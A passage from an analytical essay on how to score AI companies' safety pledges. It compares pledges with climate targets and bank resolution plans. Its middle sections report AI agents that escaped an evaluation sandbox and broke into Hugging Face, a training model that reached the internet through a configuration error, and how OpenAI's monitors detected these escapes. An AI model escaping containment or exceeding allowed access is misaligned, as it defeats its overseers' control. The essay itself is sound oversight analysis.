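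| OpenAI | 2023: no further development above "high" after safeguards | April 2025: halt at Critical until safeguards are specified, with a competitor clause; rewrite announced | Weaker |
| Google DeepMind | Unilateral pause near red lines, as the Future of Life Institute describes it | Version 3.0: some safeguards depend on what rivals do | Weaker or gone |
| Meta | "Will stop development" at its critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk | Updated framework | Weaker or gone, according to the Future of Life Institute |
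| xAI | February 2025: mostly placeholders | August 2025: "may" shut a system down | No firm pledge to lose |

### A rough survival rate

Four companies in the table made a firm pledge, and none still has it at its original strength. If a weaker pledge counts as still in force, OpenAI's qualifies, Anthropic's does not, and the other two are debatable, so between one and three of the four remain.

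The next pledge could still survive, even though none of these four did. If these were four independent cases from a larger group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the survival rate would run from zero to about 60 percent. But they are not independent, because many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, they compete for the same customers, and each can cite the others' changes as a reason for its own. Williams and Freund worry that more companies will use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

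Suppose each of the four pledges had a 15 percent chance of being rewritten per year, an invented figure, and had run for two and a half years. Each would then have about a 33 percent chance of having changed. If the companies decided independently, the chance that all four would change is only about 1 percent, so the fact that all four did would make 15 percent look far too low. If one common pressure moved all of them together, the chance would be about 33 percent, and the same record would hardly count against the estimate.

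The result also depends on which companies are counted. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks. If the four companies are among those eight and the other four have not changed their pledges, half of the pledges are intact. But most of those other companies are probably further from dangerous thresholds and have had less reason to rewrite their pledges.

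Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It gives a survival rate of one in six if the four changes count as independent failures, and one in three if they count as a single event. For a costly pause pledge at a leading company, a rater could therefore use about 25 percent over two to three years as a working figure, with a warning that 10 or 50 percent would also be defensible. In the discount formula, lowering s from 0.7 to 0.25 reduces the credit share from 0.42 to 0.15.

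### How to score a rewrite

The simplest response is to regrade the company on the day the new text takes effect, because annual or twice-yearly scorecards can be out of date. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, five weeks before version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect. A rater should also show how much each rewrite changed the score. The institute gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+ both before and after the company dropped its pause pledge. Readers cannot tell whether the change counted against Anthropic, because the panelists chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

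Regrading alone lets a company keep the benefit of a pledge it never had to honor. Suppose a company earns 0.42 points for a pause pledge in each of three annual scorecards and withdraws it before the fourth. It then gets zero for that row, the same as a rival that never made the pledge, but it ranked higher for three years. A rater could deduct a further 0.42 points, but the company would then rank below that rival, and other companies would learn that it is safer not to promise.

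When a company rewrites a pledge before it is tested, a rater should lower the estimated chance that the company's other demanding pledges will survive until they are tested. The lower estimate is based on the evidence and isn't meant as a punishment, and the rater can raise it again if the company leaves those pledges unchanged. The rater shouldn't lower the estimate for responses that are easy to carry out unless the company has a record of withdrawing those too.

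The rater can also keep the old pledge on the record for a fixed time, such as twelve months after the company announces the change. If the old trigger occurs in that time and the company goes ahead without the promised response, the rater marks the pledge "withdrawn, then triggered" and counts it as not kept. This keeps a company from benefiting from a last-minute rewrite, and has little effect on one that changed its pledge years before the trigger. For Anthropic, the rater would ask until February 2027 whether any of its models could do an entry-level researcher's work, and whether the company had published the equivalent of an affirmative case. If a company stops testing for a threshold it has abolished, the rater should report the status as unknown.

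Companies also benefit under this method from giving advance notice. A company that announces a change twelve months ahead and follows the old text until then has no mark left against it when the new text takes effect. Anthropic, by contrast, announced version 3 on the day it took effect.

A developer that publishes its reasons for changing a pledge deserves credit, but in the scorecard's row for transparency, not its row for the pledge. Anthropic sets a good example in some respects. It keeps old versions of its policy online with a dated explanation of each change, and in 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It also extended the interval to six months in the new policy, arguing that a shorter one led to rushed work. Readers can see both the missed deadline and the looser rule, and decide whether the explanation is convincing.

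Anthropic's documentation is good but has gaps. The company links marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2 and 3.1 through 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which changed the most. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks from version 3.0 without explaining why. When a developer rewrites its whole policy, a rater should ask for a table that lists every old commitment with its replacement or the reason it was removed.

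### Whether penalties discourage honest correction

Companies wrote the first frameworks with little experience, and some of their thresholds were probably wrong. In 2023 Anthropic committed to stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, if a model showed early signs that it could replicate itself and adapt on its own. A year later it decided that such abilities did not require ASL-3 and should prompt more testing instead. If that judgment was correct, a scorecard that penalized every amendment would have pushed the company to spend money on the wrong safeguards.

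Williams and Freund apply a similar argument to the pause pledge. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which it believed would leave the frontier to less careful companies. It could have kept the pledge and later invoked the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. Williams and Freund prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow.

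Their argument is a good reason to credit the explanation, but it does not justify leaving the pledge's score unchanged. When a company says it may not pause, the rater learns that a pause is less likely. The temptation for the company to minimize its own contribution to the risk also remains. Under version 3, Anthropic may still justify going ahead partly by how little its model adds to the existing risk, although its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the Risk Report.

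To avoid punishing real corrections, a rater can ask whether the new clause protects at least as well against the same danger. If it does, the score should not fall, even if the company has changed every number in the clause. Where experts disagree, the company should have to justify the change, since it holds most of the evidence. A change to the replication threshold could pass this test if outside experts accepted Anthropic's reasoning. Removing the unilateral pause could not pass, because Anthropic still recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry and says only that it cannot promise to follow those recommendations alone.

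A rater can also reduce the problem by discounting pledges from the start for the chance that they won't be kept. Williams and Freund were less troubled than others by version 3 partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If a scorecard had given the old pledge 0.15 instead of a full point, the company would lose only 0.15 by withdrawing it, and would have much less reason to keep a promise on paper that it no longer intended to carry out.

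## What happened when thresholds were reached

Some pledges are still in force when a model reaches the threshold. How companies acted in those cases is the best evidence a rater has about pledges whose thresholds have not been reached. There are few such cases, and in most of them the company had promised to add safeguards, not to stop.

| Case | Promise then in force | Basis for the trigger | Response |
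|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards at the threshold, or if Anthropic cannot show that the model is well below it | Anthropic could not rule the capability out | Release with ASL-3 safeguards |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High-standard security, and safeguards against misuse before release | OpenAI treated it as High in biology, as a precaution | Release with biological safeguards |
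| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | The same for cyber, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | OpenAI treated it as High in cyber, as a precaution | Release with cyber safeguards; dispute over misalignment |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | A halt until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard; sufficient safeguards during development | OpenAI could not rule out Critical, then confirmed it | Pause of some work, then a restricted release |

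In all four cases, the company itself declared that its model had reached the threshold or might have.

### Safeguards that came due

Anthropic explained in May 2025 that its policy required stronger safeguards for a model that had reached a threshold, and also for one that it had not yet determined to be far enough below it. Anthropic could not determine this for Claude Opus 4, so the requirement applied. A company with such a clause cannot avoid it by leaving its tests inconclusive. A rater should therefore consider that company more likely to acknowledge that its commitment has been triggered than one whose clause requires proof that a model reached the threshold.

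Anthropic had also prepared by starting to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). After assessing its next two models, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2 standard. Outsiders could test the new filters by trying to get past them, but they could not inspect the security around Opus 4's weights. Anthropic had loosened the standard's requirements for that security the same month.

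OpenAI gave notice before its first High designation in biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, it explained how it would strengthen safeguards and expand testing, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer, as High without definitive evidence that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI released it with safeguards against misuse, as the framework required. Outsiders could also test those safeguards, but OpenAI's own leaders judged whether they met the High standard.

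The cyber case of February 2026 is more doubtful. OpenAI had time to prepare, since Bloomberg Government had reported in December that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. According to Gallagher, OpenAI conceded in its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and argued that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

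The framework's text mostly supports the critics. In the entry for High cyber capability, OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the risk, but not when it lists the required safeguards. OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the framework, where a required report on misalignment safeguards is listed under long-range autonomy. But a company that cannot measure an ability has no good basis for assuming that its model lacks it. A rater could fairly mark this pledge as not kept, while noting that the dispute concerns one of several requirements and that no independent body had the power to settle it.

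Google DeepMind promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When Gallagher's organization asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run additional ones. Google may have kept its promise if it ran them before the release, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

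xAI's failure is easier to establish, because a week after setting its dishonesty limit it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent against a limit of 50, arguing that the limit did not cover coding models.

### OpenAI's halt clause and what it paused

Astra is the only one of these models for which a company had promised to halt development. The main events of 2026 were:

- August 7: OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it reached the night before. It pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter security controls.
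- August 18: A significant number of Astra workloads remain paused, while others continue. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, is also on hold.
- August 28: OpenAI restarts the large run.
- September 1: OpenAI designates Astra as Critical and declares its safeguards sufficient for release.
- Early September: OpenAI releases Astra, at first reserving advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers.

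The evidence that Astra had reached the threshold was fairly strong. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI said it was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, so the maintainers could confirm that part of the evidence.

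OpenAI has not reported stopping all work on Astra, even for a day. Its framework requires it to halt development until it has specified a Critical standard, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, and that the framework required this.

Whether OpenAI complied with the clause depends on when the clause took effect and what counts as specifying a standard. If it took effect on August 7, OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had a standard, but it stopped only some. If it took effect on September 1, OpenAI could argue that it had already specified the controls in August and so didn't need to halt. If the standard has to appear in the framework itself, development should still have been halted when Astra came out.

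Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, objects that the company designated a model Critical without first updating the framework, although it had said it expected to do so. The campaign argues that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have taken from an existing standard. The criticism is fair, although the safeguards may still be good. OpenAI also had a milder rule that required additional safeguards during development for models it forecast would reach Critical. OpenAI says it applied such safeguards to Astra from August 7 and paused work that lacked them.

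The Astra case therefore tested part of a pause pledge. OpenAI acknowledged, against its own interests, that the trigger had been met before outsiders could have proved it, and then delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It did not show that it would stop all work on its best model, or keep that work stopped if it could not find adequate safeguards. A scorecard should list the halt clause as "triggered, response disputed" and score the promise of safeguards before release in a separate row.

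Outsiders could confirm much more about the release than about the pause. Users could see the limits on cybersecurity work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity, which would inconvenience paying customers. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse about one attempt in twelve, which left OpenAI's other safeguards to stop those.

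Nobody outside OpenAI could see which training runs had stopped. California would also have had trouble enforcing a halt. Not For Private Gain points out that the halt clause is missing from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with California and European law.

### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI also stopped work after an incident in July 2026, when agents running a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks.

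The Astra finding came soon afterward, and a rater cannot tell exactly how much each of the two causes contributed to the delay. In August OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down, but in September it tied the two-week pause to the incident alone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a broader reason in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. That condition differs from the cyber threshold in the framework.

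On September 20, a model in training exploited a network configuration error to reach the internet. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the company's later approach to containing models during research and monitoring them after deployment.

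These pauses show that OpenAI can stop large training runs and that its leaders will accept a delay of about two weeks. They do not test a threshold pledge, because the framework's capability thresholds did not trigger them and OpenAI alone decided when to resume. They also followed actual breaches, whereas a threshold pledge may require a company to stop when the only sign of danger is a test result.

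OpenAI's conduct before the July attack shows why that difference matters. Not For Private Gain recounts that on June 27 responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. The September pause is better evidence of willingness, because OpenAI's own monitoring caught the problem.

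Some delays never become public in any detail. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that it had met no pushback when it used its authority. His testimony is encouraging, but without the dates, the models or the reasons, a rater cannot tell whether either request involved a threshold.

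A scorecard could list incident pauses in a separate row, with the cause and length of each. These pauses justify a slightly higher estimate of the chance that OpenAI would carry out a short pause, but they hardly change the estimate for a long one.

### Updating from kept pledges

Suppose a rater looks only at the promises of safeguards in the four main cases. The rater marks Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra as kept, and GPT-5.3-Codex as not kept. With no prior view, Laplace's rule, also called the rule of succession, gives

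(3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.67

Having no prior view means treating every rate of keeping pledges, from 0 to 1, as equally likely before the first case, so the estimate starts at 0.50. It rises to 0.67 after Opus 4 and 0.75 after ChatGPT agent, falls to 0.60 after GPT-5.3-Codex, and returns to 0.67 after Astra. On the same assumption, the true rate has a 95 percent probability of lying between about 0.28 and 0.95.

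The result changes with the rater's verdicts on the disputed cases.

| What the rater counts | Kept | Came due | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four safeguard cases, GPT-5.3-Codex not kept | 3 | 4 | 0.67 |
| The same four, all kept | 4 | 4 | 0.83 |
| The same four, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra not kept | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| The first count plus xAI's dishonesty limit, not kept | 3 | 5 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI's three cases, GPT-5.3-Codex not kept | 2 | 3 | 0.60 |
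| Halt clauses only, Astra not kept | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Halt clauses only, Astra kept | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

One kept pledge to halt gives the same estimate, 0.67, as three kept safeguard pledges out of four, but its 95 percent range is wider, from about 0.16 to 0.99. A scorecard should therefore show the number of cases beside the estimate.

A rater with a prior view can enter it as imaginary cases. Someone who expects companies to keep one such pledge in four, and is about as confident as if they had seen four cases, starts with one pledge kept and three not kept. Adding the four real cases, in which three pledges were kept, gives (1 + 3) / (4 + 4) = 0.50. The real cases move the estimate less when the rater starts with more imaginary ones, so the rater should publish both numbers.

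### Why 0.67 may not apply to a halt

Adding filters costs less than halting training because the company still has a model to sell. Safeguards do add some expense, and OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. A halt costs more the longer it lasts. If a delay costs 10 percent of revenue while it lasts, as assumed earlier, a company with revenue of $10 billion a year loses about $38 million in two weeks and $1 billion in a year. A company's willingness to halt for two weeks is therefore weak evidence that it would halt for a year, at 26 times the cost.

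A rater can allow for this by weighting the cases unequally. A company that fails to keep an easy promise is unlikely to keep a hard one, so the failure can count as a full case. Keeping an easy promise reveals much less, so each kept safeguard pledge might count as a quarter of a case. The three kept pledges then add 0.75 and the failure adds 1, for a total of 1.75, and the estimate for a halt is (0.75 + 1) / (1.75 + 2), or about 0.47. The quarter is a guess, and the estimate still depends on the rule's starting point of 0.50, which reflects a lack of information about halts.

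A separate problem is that companies declare their own triggers, so outsiders see only the ones that companies acknowledge. Suppose ten models reach thresholds, companies acknowledge four of them, and they add the promised safeguards for three. An outsider would see three pledges kept out of four, when the true record was three out of ten. In the discount formula, acknowledged cases are evidence about k, the chance that a company acts after acknowledging a trigger, but little evidence about d, the chance that it acknowledges one. Companies did make several of these declarations before they had proof that a threshold had been reached, which counts in their favor. But they may be less forthcoming when the promised response is a halt.

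A company can also choose when to declare that it has reached a threshold. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on the same day that it declared the safeguards sufficient, four days after restarting its largest run. If a company declares this only when it is ready to comply, its record will never show a period when it was required to halt. A rater should count from the first credible evidence that the threshold was reached, which for Astra came no later than August 7.

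The earlier working figure for s, the chance that a leading company's pause pledge survives until its trigger, was 0.25. With d at its invented value of 0.8, the credit share is 0.13 if k is 0.67 and 0.09 if k is 0.47. The difference is small because most of the discount comes from the chance that the company rewrites the pledge before the trigger is reached.

### Thresholds still ahead

The pledges with the most drastic responses are mostly still waiting. The table gives the companies' public positions as of early autumn 2026.

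| Threshold | Company's position |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical in biology: a model helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | Not declared; OpenAI's announced Critical finding for Astra concerned cyber |
| OpenAI, Critical in self-improvement: fully automated AI research | Not reached, according to OpenAI |
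| Anthropic, automated research: models replace its research staff at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | Not declared |
| Anthropic, delay of a "highly capable" model in either of two competitive situations | No delay announced |

According to Axios, a 186-page Anthropic report from August 2026 concluded that the company's most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described in the report. This is a judgment that the safeguards are adequate. It does not establish that the models are far from every threshold, so a rater should not record it as a dated test result.

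For Google DeepMind and Meta, the rater should enter "unknown" beside every threshold for which the company's latest model report gives no dated result.

### Drills and audits as partial tests

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial version of the report it expected to need when a model crossed its threshold for automated AI research (Anthropic, 2025). The trial report covered Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had found did not cross the threshold, and Anthropic asked an internal team and METR to review it. Anthropic stopped collecting evidence on August 20 and completed the report on October 26. A real pause could last more than two months if it had to continue until such a report was ready.

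The rehearsal seems to have been useful, because Anthropic had a sabotage risk report ready less than four months later, when it announced its finding on Claude Opus 4.6. The rehearsal was good evidence that Anthropic could produce such a report, but a rater could not have predicted from it that the company would abolish the threshold two weeks after the finding.

OpenAI tested its new monitoring on a recording of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay is a fairly easy test because the designers already know what the attack looked like. The September incident was new and therefore harder to detect, but the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a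 person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI has also built a control that can stop research workloads from producing further model output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT Home. This is evidence that OpenAI is able to stop. If a rater puts the chance that a company is able to stop at 0.8, and the chance that it is willing, if able, at 0.5, then k is the product of the two, 0.40. A convincing drill that raised the chance of being able to 0.95 would raise k only to about 0.48.

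A developer's willingness to act on its commitments is easier to observe in small decisions that recur. OpenAI's monitoring rules include an if-then commitment that may apply often. If the system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company could publish how many of these alerts it received, how many staff failed to clear in time, and how many of those led to a pause. Each pause would disrupt little, but a rater would learn whether staff follow a stopping rule when it interrupts their work.

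An outside audit can examine the part of the record that a company controls. For Astra, an auditor with access to test scores and training logs could establish when OpenAI first had evidence of Critical capability, which workloads it stopped, and whether the new controls were in place when the large run restarted. METR's review of Anthropic's trial report is a precedent for outside scrutiny before a threshold is crossed, although Anthropic redacted some of the published text. A rater could give a company points for feasibility when it passes a drill, but withhold points for conduct until an auditor has checked what the company did at a real threshold.

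## How climate and bank assessors treat promises not yet due

Few AI pledges have come due, so a rater may also want to look at fields with a longer record. Climate researchers rate national targets decades before they are due, and bank supervisors rate plans for a bank failure that may never happen.

### Sorting net-zero targets by confidence

A country with a net-zero target promises that by a certain year, often around 2050, it will emit no more greenhouse gas than it removes from the air. Some projections of global warming assume that countries will meet these targets, which is like giving the promises full credit on a scorecard. Others count only current policies, which is like giving the promises no credit. *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*, a 2023 paper in the journal Science by Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues, reports that warming levels off between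 1.5 and 2°C in the first group of projections and reaches 2.5 to 3°C by 2100 in the second.

Rogelj and colleagues asked whether each country's climate target was legally binding, whether a credible plan guided its implementation, and whether existing policies would put emissions on a downward path over the next decade. Targets that did well on all three tests got a "higher" confidence rating, and the rest got "lower" or "much lower". The European Union's target got the higher rating, but about 90 percent of the targets did not.

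A target needed more than legal force to get the higher rating. CarbonCopy's *World at high risk due to the credibility gap* reports that 12 of the 35 targets were legally binding. If only three or four targets got the higher rating, at least eight of the legally binding ones must have done badly on another test. Australia, for example, had put its target into law, but Insurance Journal's *Most Nations Aiming for Net-Zero Fail to Meet Targets, Study Shows* (2023) lists it among the laggards. China and the United States, the two largest emitters, were both rated "lower".

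Rogelj and colleagues then projected warming five times, counting more of the promises each time.

| Promises counted | Projected warming |
|---|---|
| None, only current policies | 2.6°C |
| Higher-confidence net-zero targets | 2.4°C |
| Higher- and lower-confidence net-zero targets | 2.0°C |
| All net-zero targets | 1.9°C |
| All net-zero targets and all national pledges for 2030 | 1.7°C |

The last figure is the peak during the century. The first two are for 2100, when temperatures would still be rising. Both have a range of 1.7 to 3.0°C, depending on assumptions about future emissions, so the 0.2°C reduction from the most credible targets is small compared with the uncertainty.

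Together, the net-zero targets lower the projection by 0.7°C, and 0.4°C of that comes from the lower-confidence group, which includes China and the United States. Measuring the warming that depends on doubtful promises is therefore more informative than counting them. A rater of AI companies could similarly give more weight to a pause pledge from a leading developer than to several from companies far behind.

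Each projection in this method counts a group of targets either completely or not at all, so nobody has to estimate the chance that a country will keep its promise. A rater could apply the method to Company A from the earlier example, which kept three of ten pledges, broke one and has six untested. Suppose the rater has higher confidence in one of the six, lower confidence in three and much lower confidence in two. Company A scores 30 percent on conduct alone, 40 percent with the higher-confidence pledge added, 70 percent with the three lower-confidence pledges as well, and 90 percent with all six. Readers can choose the score that matches their own trust in the company, and the rater does not need values for the discount formula.

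The rater would still have to justify the sorting. Most net-zero dates are decades away, so nobody can yet check whether countries with higher ratings keep their promises more often.

A low rating does not imply bad faith. Rogelj and colleagues point out that targets naturally come before implementation, and that a target certain to be met adds no ambition. An AI company could fairly say the same about a pledge that requires safeguards nobody has built yet, if the company is working on them.

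### A withdrawn pledge and a narrower gap

The United States, which got a "lower" rating in 2023, has since withdrawn from the Paris Agreement, under which countries submit their climate pledges. The withdrawal is consistent with that rating, but one case is not enough to validate the ratings.

Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports newer projections from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) that warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries also carry out their pledges in full, and about 2.1°C if they meet their net-zero targets as well. The projections are not broken down by the credibility of the targets, so they don't update the middle rows of the table. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* quotes a co-author of the UNEP report, who says the outlook worsened from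 the previous year because of the American withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions.

UNEP measures the gap between the emissions cuts that countries have pledged and those expected from their current policies. After the withdrawal, it replaced the American pledge with current American policies, which made the gap appear to narrow although governments had made little overall progress in closing it. Withdrawing a pledge can similarly raise an AI company's score if the scorecard divides its points by its number of pledges.

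### Early tests that capability thresholds lack

Many countries also have targets for 2030 and 2035, so observers can test part of a 2050 promise long before 2050. The G20 countries are collectively not on track for their 2030 targets, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). Japan Beyond Coal's *UN "Emissions Gap Report 2025"* reports that seven of them will probably meet theirs, but few G20 members are on a clear path to net zero. Meeting a nearer, easier target is therefore only weak evidence that a country will meet a harder one, just as adding filters is weak evidence that an AI company would halt training.

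Capability thresholds often have no such milestones. OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical self-improvement, for instance, sets no deadline for having the safeguards ready. The company could promise to publish its standard for those safeguards by one date and to pass an outside security test by another. A rater could then grade each milestone when it came due, even if no model ever reached the threshold.

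The comparison with climate has limits. A net-zero date arrives whatever the country does, and everyone measures emissions in the same unit. An AI trigger may never occur, and if it does, the company that made the pledge is usually the one to declare it. Because emissions add up, researchers can convert 35 promises into one temperature, but nobody can convert a set of pause pledges into an amount of risk. A scorecard's total therefore measures only the companies' promises and conduct.

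Assessors can agree on a unit and still be unable to tell whether emissions are falling. UNEP estimates that the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, 0.1 billion less than the year before, but the estimate is too uncertain to confirm a decline.

### How American regulators judge living wills

A resolution plan, or living will, describes how a large bank could fail in an orderly way. It resembles an if-then commitment more than a climate target does, because it has a trigger (the bank's failure) and a response that may never be needed.

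In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review banks' resolution plans. By law, they assess whether a plan is "not credible" or would not facilitate an orderly resolution under the Bankruptcy Code, as the FDIC explained in 2016. In April of that year they ruled on eight banks' plans and jointly rejected five: those of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. It was the first time they had jointly found any plan not credible, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Judgment on 2015 Domestic First Wave Resolution Plans* (2016).

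*Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans* (Grosshandler, Krimminger and O'Neal, 2016) reports that the Fed and the FDIC disagreed about the plans of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. These were a quarter of the plans that the two expert bodies judged by the same standard. Panels that grade AI companies have less information and should expect to disagree at least as often, which is a reason to publish the spread of their grades.

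Regulators found weaknesses in banks' plans without waiting for a bank to fail. American Banker reported that their concerns included liquidity (cash and assets a bank can quickly turn into cash), services shared between a bank's separate entities, and the governance mechanisms that could trigger a bank's failure. With shared services, for example, the collapse of a subsidiary that runs the computers for all the others could stop the rest of the bank from working.

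The five banks had until October 1, 2016, to fix the deficiencies, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Find Certain Bank Living Wills ‘Not Credible’* (2016). Dawn reported that those that failed could face stricter capital, leverage or liquidity requirements and have to sell assets or operations. In December 2016 the regulators announced that four banks had fixed their plans but Wells Fargo had not. They barred Wells Fargo from establishing international bank entities or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries, and lifted the restrictions in April 2017 after it corrected its plan.

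A rater of AI companies can copy much of this procedure by naming each defect in a pledge, setting a date for the company to correct it and then regrading the company. But the rater cannot impose the penalties, so a company could ignore the deadline with little consequence.

### Credit Suisse's good marks

Regulators had approved Credit Suisse's plans before its crisis came. The bank's supervisor was the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA). Three plans covered different stages of a crisis.

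| Plan | Purpose | Assessment before the crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery plan, by the bank | Stabilize the bank without government intervention | FINMA approved it in 2022 but asked for improvements | The measures were not enough |
| Swiss emergency plan, by the bank | Keep deposits, loans and payments going in Switzerland if the group fails | FINMA approved it as "effective and ready to implement" | Not activated |
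| Resolution plan, by FINMA | Restructure or liquidate the whole group | The bank's preparations got full marks | Ready for signature but not used |

Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that FINMA published the full marks in April 2023, about five weeks after the rescue, and stressed that they described the period before it. The marks were not necessarily wrong, because the top mark, green, meant that the preparatory work was complete and the requirements were defined, according to FINMA's *Focus on the large global Swiss banks*. Green was not a forecast that anyone would use the plan, though a reader could easily have taken it for one.

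Credit Suisse's recovery plan is the closest parallel to a pause pledge because the bank's own managers had to carry it out. The plan included selling assets and stopping new business to save cash, but FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) reports that the bank did little of either. Sale prices were far below those the plan had assumed, and managers were unwilling to take steps that would have affected their core strategy, such as selling parts of the wealth management division. In October 2022 the bank decided against emergency loans from the central bank because it feared the stigma.

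FINMA was defending its own supervision in this report, so it had a reason to emphasize the managers' reluctance. Still, its account gives an AI rater grounds to ask whether a company's leaders would carry out any promised response that would damage their business, since approval of Credit Suisse's written plan did not settle that question.

### Why the authorities chose a merger

By March 19, 2023, FINMA had prepared an order to restructure Credit Suisse. The order would have wiped out shareholders, canceled one class of bonds and converted another into shares, adding about 73 billion Swiss francs of capital. FINMA would also have replaced the chair of the board. Foreign regulators had said the night before that they saw no obstacles. But the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS, the country's other large international bank, to take over Credit Suisse.

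FINMA explains that a takeover would restore confidence at once, while a restructuring might not, and that no authority had ever restructured a bank of this global importance. The authorities also considered that if a merger failed, they could still use the bonds to absorb losses, but if a restructuring failed, only bankruptcy would be left. Either option needed state-backed liquidity, because a restructuring would have created capital but no cash.

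BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) quotes the Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, who said that winding up a bank like Credit Suisse was legally possible but "the economic damage would be considerable". Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, complained that the Swiss had not followed the "playbook", which left markets unsure whether authorities would ever use resolution on a big bank. Arturo Bris, a finance professor, called the rules "totally useless" in practice.

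The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, disagreed and concluded that the framework had given the Swiss "an executable alternative", according to finews.asia's *FSB*. FINMA adds that the prepared order was probably a strong incentive for the bank, presumably because its owners would have fared worse under the order. An unused plan can be valuable as an incentive, so Bris goes too far, but nobody can confirm that the restructuring would have worked.

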